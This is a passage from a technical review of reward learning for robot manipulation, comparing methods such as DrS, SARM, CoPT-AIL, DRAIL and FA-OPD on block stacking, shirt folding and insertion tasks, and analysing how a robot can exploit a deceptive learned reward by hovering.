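Without further training, the policies trained in simulation succeeded in 64% of 25 lifting trials and 35% of 20 stacking trials on a real arm. The robot reached the block in every stacking trial and lifted it in 80% of them, so most stacking failures came after the lift. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower performance partly to differences between the simulation and the real setup, such as the soft foam of the real blocks.

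### One discriminator for each stage

A robot earns a stage reward for grasping the block, but not for getting closer to grasping it. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) adds a reward for this progress, using discriminators that separate successful trajectories from failed ones instead of the expert's from the learner's. The method needs a *stage indicator* for each stage, a yes-or-no test such as whether both fingers are touching the object with some force.

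Each stage k has its own discriminator. Its positive examples are trajectories that got past stage k, and its negative examples are trajectories that did not. A state s in stage k earns

R(s) = k + ⅓ · tanh(D_k(s)),

where D_k is the discriminator's raw output, which can be any number. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the reward is between −0.33 and 0.33 in stage 0 and between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1. If stage 1 begins when the robot holds the block, an empty hover can never earn as much per step as holding it, however much the hover looks like a finished stack.

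This guarantee applies to single steps, not whole episodes. In the worst case, a hovering robot earns 0.33 at every step, while a beginner earns 0.67 when it holds the block and −0.33 when it does not. The beginner has to hold the block for two thirds of the episode to earn as much as the hovering robot. In practice, the reward for hovering should be lower, because every episode in which the robot hovers without ever grasping is a negative example for the first discriminator.

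The labels also stay correct as the policy improves, because a completed stack is a positive example no matter what built it. Mu and colleagues chose this approach mainly so that new policies could learn from the finished reward.

They tested it in simulation on picking and placing objects, turning faucets and opening cabinet doors. For pick-and-place, they learned the reward with 74 objects and then trained new policies on about 1,600 others. On all three tasks, the new policies did better with the learned reward than with the stage number alone. On pick-and-place and faucets, they did about as well as with hand-written rewards.

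The stage indicators took much less work than a full reward. The hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door had over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers, and took its developers over a month. Mu and colleagues needed only two tests, one for grasping the handle and one for opening the door far enough. Demonstrations are optional in their method, though they used 100 or 200 for each kind of task. When they reduced pick-and-place from three stages to two, new policies learned more slowly, and with a single stage they did not learn at all.

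In one of their comparisons, GAIL ended with about the same success rate as DrS on the pick-and-place training tasks, which complicates the case against adversarial imitation. GAIL's policy had evidently learned to grasp, although its reward failed to train new policies on other objects, even when combined with the stage number.

The discount factor may be part of the reason. Mu and colleagues list a value of 0.8 for DrS, and if they also used it for GAIL, a reward ten steps ahead counted for 11% of its full value. ADS would set the discount factor to 0.8 for a robot that had mastered about seven steps. The tasks, the demonstrations and the robot's controls also differed from those in the block experiments, so this explanation needs a direct test.

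### Estimating progress from video

A simulator can check whether a gripper is holding a block, but there is no simple test for whether a crumpled T-shirt is flat enough to fold. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge this from video. People first mark where each step begins and ends in a set of demonstrations. The method then calculates the average share of the task's time that each step takes and uses these shares to label every frame with a progress value between 0 and 1.

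In one set of T-shirt demonstrations, for example, grabbing the shirt took 5% of the time, moving it 5%, flattening it 25% and folding it 55%. A frame halfway through folding therefore has a progress value of 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.625. Chen and colleagues report that labels based only on elapsed time could give a fully flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8, because some people take much longer than others to flatten it.

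The model first estimates the current step and then the progress within it. Its training data also includes clips in which the last few frames run backwards, so that it learns that progress can be lost. Without these clips, it overestimated progress when the robot failed.

An earlier progress model, ReWiND, made a mistake very similar to the hovering problem. In one episode, a robot nearly finished folding a shirt, crumpled it again and then put it in the corner where folded shirts belong. ReWiND gave this "fake finish" a high score, while SARM's estimate fell. In a test on 36 real attempts, SARM identified all 12 failures and ReWiND identified seven.

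Chen and colleagues mainly used these estimates to improve behavioural cloning. Parts of a demonstration that make faster progress receive more weight, and parts that lose progress receive none. They tested four policies on a real two-armed robot, with 12 attempts from each starting condition:

| Training | Successes from a flat shirt | Successes from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on all 200 hours of demonstrations | 1 | 0 |
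| Cloning on the 20 hours with the fastest demonstrations | 7 | 0 |
| Cloning weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| Cloning weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

With so few attempts, the difference between ten and seven could be due to chance, but the difference between eight and zero almost certainly is not.

These results show that the model can recognise useful parts of demonstrations, but not that a robot could safely practise with its estimates as rewards. In weighted cloning, the robot does not search for behaviour that earns a high score, so it has little opportunity to exploit errors in the estimates. The only reinforcement learning test was picking up a cube in simulation, starting from a cloned policy that already had a high success rate.

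Marking the steps is the main extra work. For the T-shirt, Chen and colleagues used 500 demonstrations divided into five steps and 200 others divided into eight. A successor, *SARM2* (2026), is meant to avoid marking up every new task by using a shared set of basic actions as the stages for many tasks.

### A success classifier and a human operator

A reward for completion alone can be enough with human help. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a classifier for each task to detect completion. The robot receives a positive reward if the classifier detects completion and zero otherwise.

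Hovering with an empty gripper earns nothing under this reward unless the classifier mistakes it for success. This can happen because the classifier learns from data collected in advance, and Mu and colleagues warn that a robot can easily exploit a reward trained only on fixed data by finding states the data did not cover. A person supervising the robot could notice such mistakes and add the misleading scenes to the classifier's training data.

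Because the reward is so sparse, the robot needs help finding its first successes. It starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, which make up half of every training batch. A person also watches it practise and can take over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. The learning algorithm stores these corrections and trains on them.

Luo and colleagues trained real robots to assemble parts of a computer motherboard, a car dashboard, an IKEA shelf and a timing belt, among other tasks. Almost all the policies reached near-perfect success rates after one to two and a half hours of training. On average, their success rates were about double those of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they completed the tasks 1.8 times as fast.

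These are the strongest results on real contact-rich tasks among the methods that reward achievement, and they required far less practice than the roughly 28 hours of movement in the stacking simulations. However, Luo and colleagues found the corrections crucial, particularly on tasks that were hard to learn from scratch, so the results do not show that a success classifier is enough by itself. As in SC-AIRL, a person can supply experience the robot would otherwise lack.

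### Failures without a learned reward

A robot trained without rewards can also get stuck near the end of a contact-rich task. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained the models by imitation on 100 human demonstrations per task, without reinforcement learning or a discriminator.

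They describe two kinds of failure. In a *precision failure*, the robot cannot make the tiny corrections the task requires, so it might press a plug against the rim of the socket without getting it in. In a *force failure*, the robot does not respond correctly to the forces it senses. It might stop before the plug is fully seated, or keep pushing a key that has already reached the end of the lock.

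Precision failures may partly result from how these models learn. Like diffusion policies, they produce a movement by gradually removing noise. Small corrections depend on the last part of this process, when little noise remains, but standard training includes few examples of it. The paper's method, FACT, samples this part about six times as often. It also gives the model the current force at the robot's wrist and the readings from the previous two seconds.

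Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested each method 40 times per task on a real arm. The table compares FACT with π0.5, the model it builds on, and ForceVLA, the best earlier method in the study:

| Task | π0.5 | ForceVLA | FACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a power plug | 30% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Inserting a USB connector | 37.5% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Pushing a button until it locks | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
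| Erasing a whiteboard | 100% | 77.5% | 90% |
| Inserting a key | 15% | 42.5% | 60% |
| Average | 39% | 40.5% | 66% |

Changing only the noise sampling raised π0.5's average to 56%. The improvement on the USB connector was too small to rule out chance. The force readings mattered most for the button and the key. When Parés-Morlans and colleagues trained and tested FACT with random numbers in place of the readings, its success rate fell from 75% to 17.5% on the button and from 60% to 5% on the key. They had designed both tasks to be difficult without force readings, for example by using keys that looked identical but had different lengths.

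Even FACT failed in about a third of all attempts. If a robot trained with adversarial imitation stopped just short of full insertion, an experimenter might blame a deceptive reward for a precision or force failure. Training a cloned policy with the same sensors and demonstrations can help distinguish the two. If that policy fails at the same point, the learned reward is probably not the main cause.

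Touch could also improve the reward itself. In *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) encode the robot's movements and fingertip sensor readings together. They train a model on the expert's encoded data and use it to score how closely a policy's predicted movement and touch match the expert's. Such a score could distinguish a gripper holding a block from an empty one on the same path, which the image features in the basketball task did not do well enough.

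On four real tasks, including peeling a cucumber and flipping a fried egg, policies that generated these combined codes had average success rates 21.0 to 36.5 percentage points higher than policies that received touch readings but generated only movements. These gains came from the new representation, before Zheng and colleagues used the score as a reward. They then used it to refine a policy from recorded attempts, which raised its success rate at peeling and reduced an indirect measure of force error by 75%. They did not let a robot practise freely to maximise the score, so it is not known whether a robot could find a dead end that scores well.

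## Better starting points and better discriminators

In the block experiments, behavioural cloning stacked blocks better than DAC did. One possible remedy is to clone the expert first and then improve the clone with adversarial training, so that the robot can already grasp when it starts to practise. Ablett and colleagues tried this with guided play, starting from policies trained by multitask BC. They hoped to reduce the amount of practice, but they report, without giving figures, that final performance was worse than with training from scratch.

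*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier studies, including the one by Orsini and colleagues, in which cloning the policy before adversarial training brought little benefit. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after that training began.

### Why a cloned policy loses its head start

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of cloned skills to the reward. A new discriminator has random weights, so its first rewards are unrelated to the task. Training the policy on these rewards can destroy the cloned skills before the discriminator has learned to reward them.

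Their analysis concerns the *imitation gap*, the difference in true return between the expert and the learner. After K rounds of adversarial training, the gap is at most

reward error / K + policy error / (ηK) + sampling error + optimisation error,

where η sets the size of each policy update. The policy error measures how far the starting policy's action probabilities are from the expert's, and cloning reduces it. The reward error compares the expert's lead over the starting policy under the true reward with its lead under the initial learned reward. Suppose the expert's true return is 100 and the clone's is 60, but an untrained discriminator gives them 10 and 12. The expert's lead is 40 under the true reward and −2 under the learned one, so the reward error is 42. Cloning the policy does nothing to reduce it.

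This is an upper limit on the gap, so it does not prove that an untrained reward ruins the clone. In the guided play result, it can explain why a head start disappears, but not why the policy is still worse at the end of a long run. The reward error is divided by K, so an error of 42 adds 4.2 to the limit after 10 rounds but only 0.04 after 1,000.

Other differences may have contributed in guided play. The theory assumes that the learner knows its Q-values exactly, but a real Q-function also starts untrained and can mislead the policy just as badly. Ablett and colleagues also cloned only the average action in each state, not the spread of actions around it, which controls how much the robot explores. They did not investigate the cause and report no test of plain DAC starting from a single-task clone.

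### Turning the clone into a reward

CoPT-AIL, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, starts with a useful reward as well as a useful policy. It copies the cloned policy π_BC and uses the copy as the initial reward:

r(s, a) = log π_BC(a|s).

If the clone closes the gripper around the blue block with probability 0.8 and moves away with probability 0.01, the rewards for these actions are −0.22 and −4.61. Adversarial training then adjusts the reward as usual.

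The justification depends on an assumption about the expert. Xu and colleagues assume that it is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it chooses better actions more often but never rules any action out:

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, taking logarithms gives

log π_E(a|s) = r_true(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

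The right-hand side is the true reward with potential-based shaping, where V is the potential. Since shaping shifts every policy's return equally, a perfect clone would reduce the reward error to zero without recovering the true reward.

Xu and colleagues argue that compounding errors do little harm here, because the reward evaluates only one action at a time in a given state. Near the expert's states, the clone's probabilities should still be accurate.

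The expert, however, never hovers above the green block with an empty gripper. If it were in that position, it would go back for the blue block, so it would rarely stay still. A clone therefore has no examples of this situation. If it generalises from the finished stack, it may give staying still a probability of 0.8, and hovering then earns −0.22 per step, as much as correct stacking.

Suppose every expert action also has a probability of 0.8, and every departure from the expert's path has a probability of 0.01. Over 360 steps without discounting, the returns are:

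| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Following the expert throughout | −80.3 |
| One wrong move to the green block, then hovering | −84.7 |
| Dropping the block twice, then recovering | −89.1 |

Hovering again earns less than stacking but more than a clumsy attempt, so reward pretraining does not remove the trap. It may make the trap less likely, because the robot starts with some ability to grasp. In the six-state example, the correct route became the better choice once the learner completed it more than two thirds of the time. A cloned policy above that level would start outside the trap, provided early training did not damage it.

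### What the theorem promises

The main theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, episodes of H steps, and N demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it states that with high probability CoPT-AIL's imitation gap after K rounds is at most

C|S||A|H² / (KN) + √(|S||A|H² / N) + √(|S||A|H⁴ / (KN)).

The first term is the reward error, which now shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The corresponding limit for a standard method without pretraining is

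√(|S||A|H² / K) + √(|S||A|H³ / N) + √(H⁴ / K).

Two of these terms depend only on the number of rounds, so more demonstrations cannot reduce them. According to Xu and colleagues' appendix, CoPT-AIL has the better limit when N is at least about C√(|S||A|H² / K).

The difficulty for manipulation is the constant C, the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, of how often the clone is in a state to how often the expert is. If, at some time step, the clone were hovering with an empty gripper in 20% of episodes and the expert in 0.1%, C would be at least 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the clone makes mistakes that the expert almost never makes, such as skipping the grasp. The theorem also does not cover neural networks or continuous states, and the block experiments used both.

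### Tests without a grasp

Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using 10 or 20 expert trajectories per task and three random seeds. Most of the tasks involve walking, hopping or running, and none requires grasping. In the one closest to manipulation, a finger spins a hinged object.

CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the competing methods on all eight tasks. On four of them, including the finger task, it came close to expert performance with much less practice. Pretraining only the policy gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. Policy pretraining and the full method differed only in the starting reward, so comparing them gives better evidence for the role of the reward than the theoretical limit does.

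Xu and colleagues also measured the reward error on six tasks, using the true reward and dividing by the length of the episode:

| Task | Untrained reward | Pretrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 56.76 | 1.51 |
| Walker Run | 52.44 | 1.49 |
| Hopper Hop | 35.21 | 0.63 |
| Finger Spin | 27.66 | 1.93 |
| Hopper Stand | 7.30 | 1.84 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 2.69 | −10.77 |

The error fell sharply on five tasks. On Cartpole Swingup it became negative and larger in magnitude, meaning the pretrained reward exaggerated the expert's lead. A negative error does not raise the theoretical limit, and CoPT-AIL learned quickly on that task.

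The pretrained reward's average margin for expert data over the robot's own data also stayed about as large after the change to adversarial training. For a stacking robot, it would be more useful to compare the reward for hovering with an empty gripper before and after that change.

### Starting episodes from the expert's states

A robot can also practise the end of a task before it has learned the beginning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this by resetting the learner to states from the demonstrations. In some stacking episodes, the simulator would place the blue block in the closed gripper, so the robot would only have to carry and release it. Other episodes would start at the grasp or on the way to the block.

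Starting a learner partway along the expert's path can greatly shorten its search. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one sequence succeeds. A learner that always starts at the beginning has about a million sequences to search. If it starts at the expert's last step, learns which choice is right and then moves back one step at a time, it needs about 40 trials. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar tree to explain why a learner with a good reward still has to explore. Even if only the expert's path has a high reward, a standard algorithm must try the other paths to learn that they are worse.

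Resets would remove the trap in the six-state example. A learner that starts with the block lifted cannot take the shortcut, which exists only in the original starting position. It can learn the value of carrying the block, then of lifting it, then of grasping it. Back at the original start, it would prefer reaching for the block to taking the shortcut.

On a robot, resets do not correct a discriminator that confuses an empty hover with a finished stack, and they also change the data that the discriminator compares. If half of the episodes start with the block in the gripper, the learner's data contain many examples of carrying, even if the robot can never pick up the block itself. The reward for carrying may then fall too early. For training that mixes ordinary starts with resets, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as future work, using a separate discriminator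 for each kind of start and giving the learner the lower of the two rewards.

On Zhu and colleagues' simulated arm, resets were not enough to make the GAIL reward work for stacking without a task reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* used resets to make a GAIL-like method learn from less practice. Xu and colleagues compared CoPT-AIL with that paper's algorithm, FILTER, and with HyPE, from Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as both on the eight control tasks, so resets are not the only way to reduce practice there. The comparison is weak evidence about stacking, where the difficult step is a grasp.

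Resets are much harder on real robots. A simulator can restore the position and speed of every object, but on a real arm, somebody would have to put the block between the fingers at the right angle and with the right grip, then move the arm to the recorded position. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that it is unclear how to reset a learner to arbitrary states in the real world.

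Guided play is a partial substitute because its Lift policy can hand over to the Stack policy mid-task. No one has to reset the scene, but the robot must first learn to lift.

### Using the expert's next action

Adding expert transitions to the replay buffer avoids physical resets. This did not fix DAC's failure on stacking, possibly because DAC estimates the value of even an expert's grasp from what its own still-poor policy would do next.

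*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) combines expert transitions with a change to the Q-value updates that could address this problem. In expert states, the updates use the expert's next action instead of the policy's. For example, if the grasp earns a reward of 0.5, the discount factor is 0.99, and the next action is worth 1 under the policy but 8 under the expert, the target for the grasp rises from 1.49 to 8.42. The high value of a finished stack could then spread back along the demonstration before the policy had learned to carry a block.

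The two changes significantly sped up learning on a standard set of simulated control tasks, but the paper did not test them on stacking or insertion. They also leave the discriminator unchanged, so if it rewards an empty hover nearly as much as a finished stack, the hover's Q-value can rise too. A higher value for grasping would still push the policy more strongly to leave the hover, and the changes would be easy to test in DAC.

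### Scoring a movement by how well a model reconstructs it

Other researchers have kept the starting point and replaced the discriminator. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Their method, DRAIL, scores a state-action pair as follows:

1. Add random noise to the pair.
2. Have the model predict the noise under the label "expert" and again under the label "learner".
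3. Measure the prediction errors, E_expert and E_learner.
4. Convert the difference into a probability:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E_learner − E_expert) / τ)).

DRAIL sets the temperature τ to 1. If the errors are 0.2 for the expert label and 1.2 for the learner label, D is 0.73. The reward log D − log(1 − D) equals the learner-label error minus the expert-label error, divided by τ, so the reward in this example is 1.

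An ordinary discriminator reduces each pair to one number and can rely on any few features that separate the two sets of data. As *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) points out, a diffusion discriminator must predict a noise pattern with many dimensions. For the stacking robot, a pair contains 63 numbers, and the blue block's position affects a dozen of them. A model that ignored the block would predict the noise in those numbers poorly, so a diffusion discriminator might separate an empty hover from a finished stack more reliably than an ordinary one.

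Lai and colleagues report that DRAIL's rewards are smoother and more precise than GAIL's, and they plot both for an expert whose actions follow a broken sine curve. But a smoother reward may not be better for stacking, where the suspected problem was that the reward changed too little between an empty hover and a finished stack. A useful discriminator would have to produce a reward that changed gradually as the gripper approached the block and sharply when the robot left without it.

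The learner label matters too. An earlier method, *DiffAIL* (2023), also gives high rewards for low diffusion errors and trains its model adversarially. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* warns that if the model is trained only on expert data and then kept fixed, a policy can find states that are very different from the expert's but have a low error. The same warning applies to the touch-based score of Zheng and colleagues, which comes from a model of expert data alone.

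### A flow model that also suggests actions

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, in which a model learns the direction from random noise to real data. Its method, FA-OPD, computes D with DRAIL's formula, but uses the model's errors in predicting this direction and sets τ to 0.1.

The stated purpose of the temperature τ is to keep D from jumping to 0 or 1, but a temperature below 1 pushes D closer to those extremes. If the two errors differ by 1, D is 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. The reward also becomes steeper, rising from 1 to 10 for the same difference. This setting may still work well in practice.

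The flow model also generates an action that the expert might take in each state the robot visits, and training penalises the squared distance between this action and the robot's. Wan and colleagues added these direct corrections because the learned reward can be unreliable far from the demonstrations. Combining the reward with a moderate penalty worked better than using the reward alone or a very strong penalty.

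For stacking, these corrections could be more important than the new discriminator. At the start of an episode, the model would guide the robot toward the blue block, much as a cloned policy would, so the robot would not have to discover the grasp by chance. But in an empty hover, the model might treat the scene as a finished stack and guide the robot to stay still. The method could therefore make the robot less likely to start hovering without helping it stop.

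### Results on picking and rotating objects

Wan and colleagues tested FA-OPD on six simulated tasks with four random seeds. Two of the tasks involved manipulation. In Fetch-pick, a robot arm had to pick up an object, and in Hand-rotate, a robot hand had to rotate one. FA-OPD succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts on both, and it learned faster and reached a higher final success rate than GAIL, AIRL and DRAIL.

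They then made the starting and goal positions vary more widely than in the demonstrations. On Fetch-pick, the results after 10 million training steps were:

| Method | Result as the variation increased |
|---|---|
| GAIL and AIRL | Fell to zero success |
| DRAIL | Roughly stable up to 1.25 times the original variation, then a sharp drop |
| Cloning with diffusion or flow models | Steady decline |
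| FA-OPD | Hardly any decline up to 2.25 times the original variation |

On Hand-rotate, FA-OPD stayed above 95% with up to 1.5 times the original variation, while GAIL fell from about 91% to nearly 50% when the variation increased only slightly.

DRAIL's results are better evidence of what a new discriminator can do alone, because FA-OPD also used the suggested actions. DRAIL still worked with some extra variation on Fetch-pick but failed with more, so modelling the expert's data in greater detail does not reliably prevent failure.

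Fetch-pick is the test closest to the stacking problem, because it requires a grasp and ordinary adversarial imitation sometimes failed completely. Wan and colleagues report success rates but not what the robots did when they failed. The robots may have hovered over the goal, pushed the object away or never approached it. Recordings of the GAIL runs, with the reward at each step, would show whether FA-OPD had overcome a deceptive reward or a different fault.
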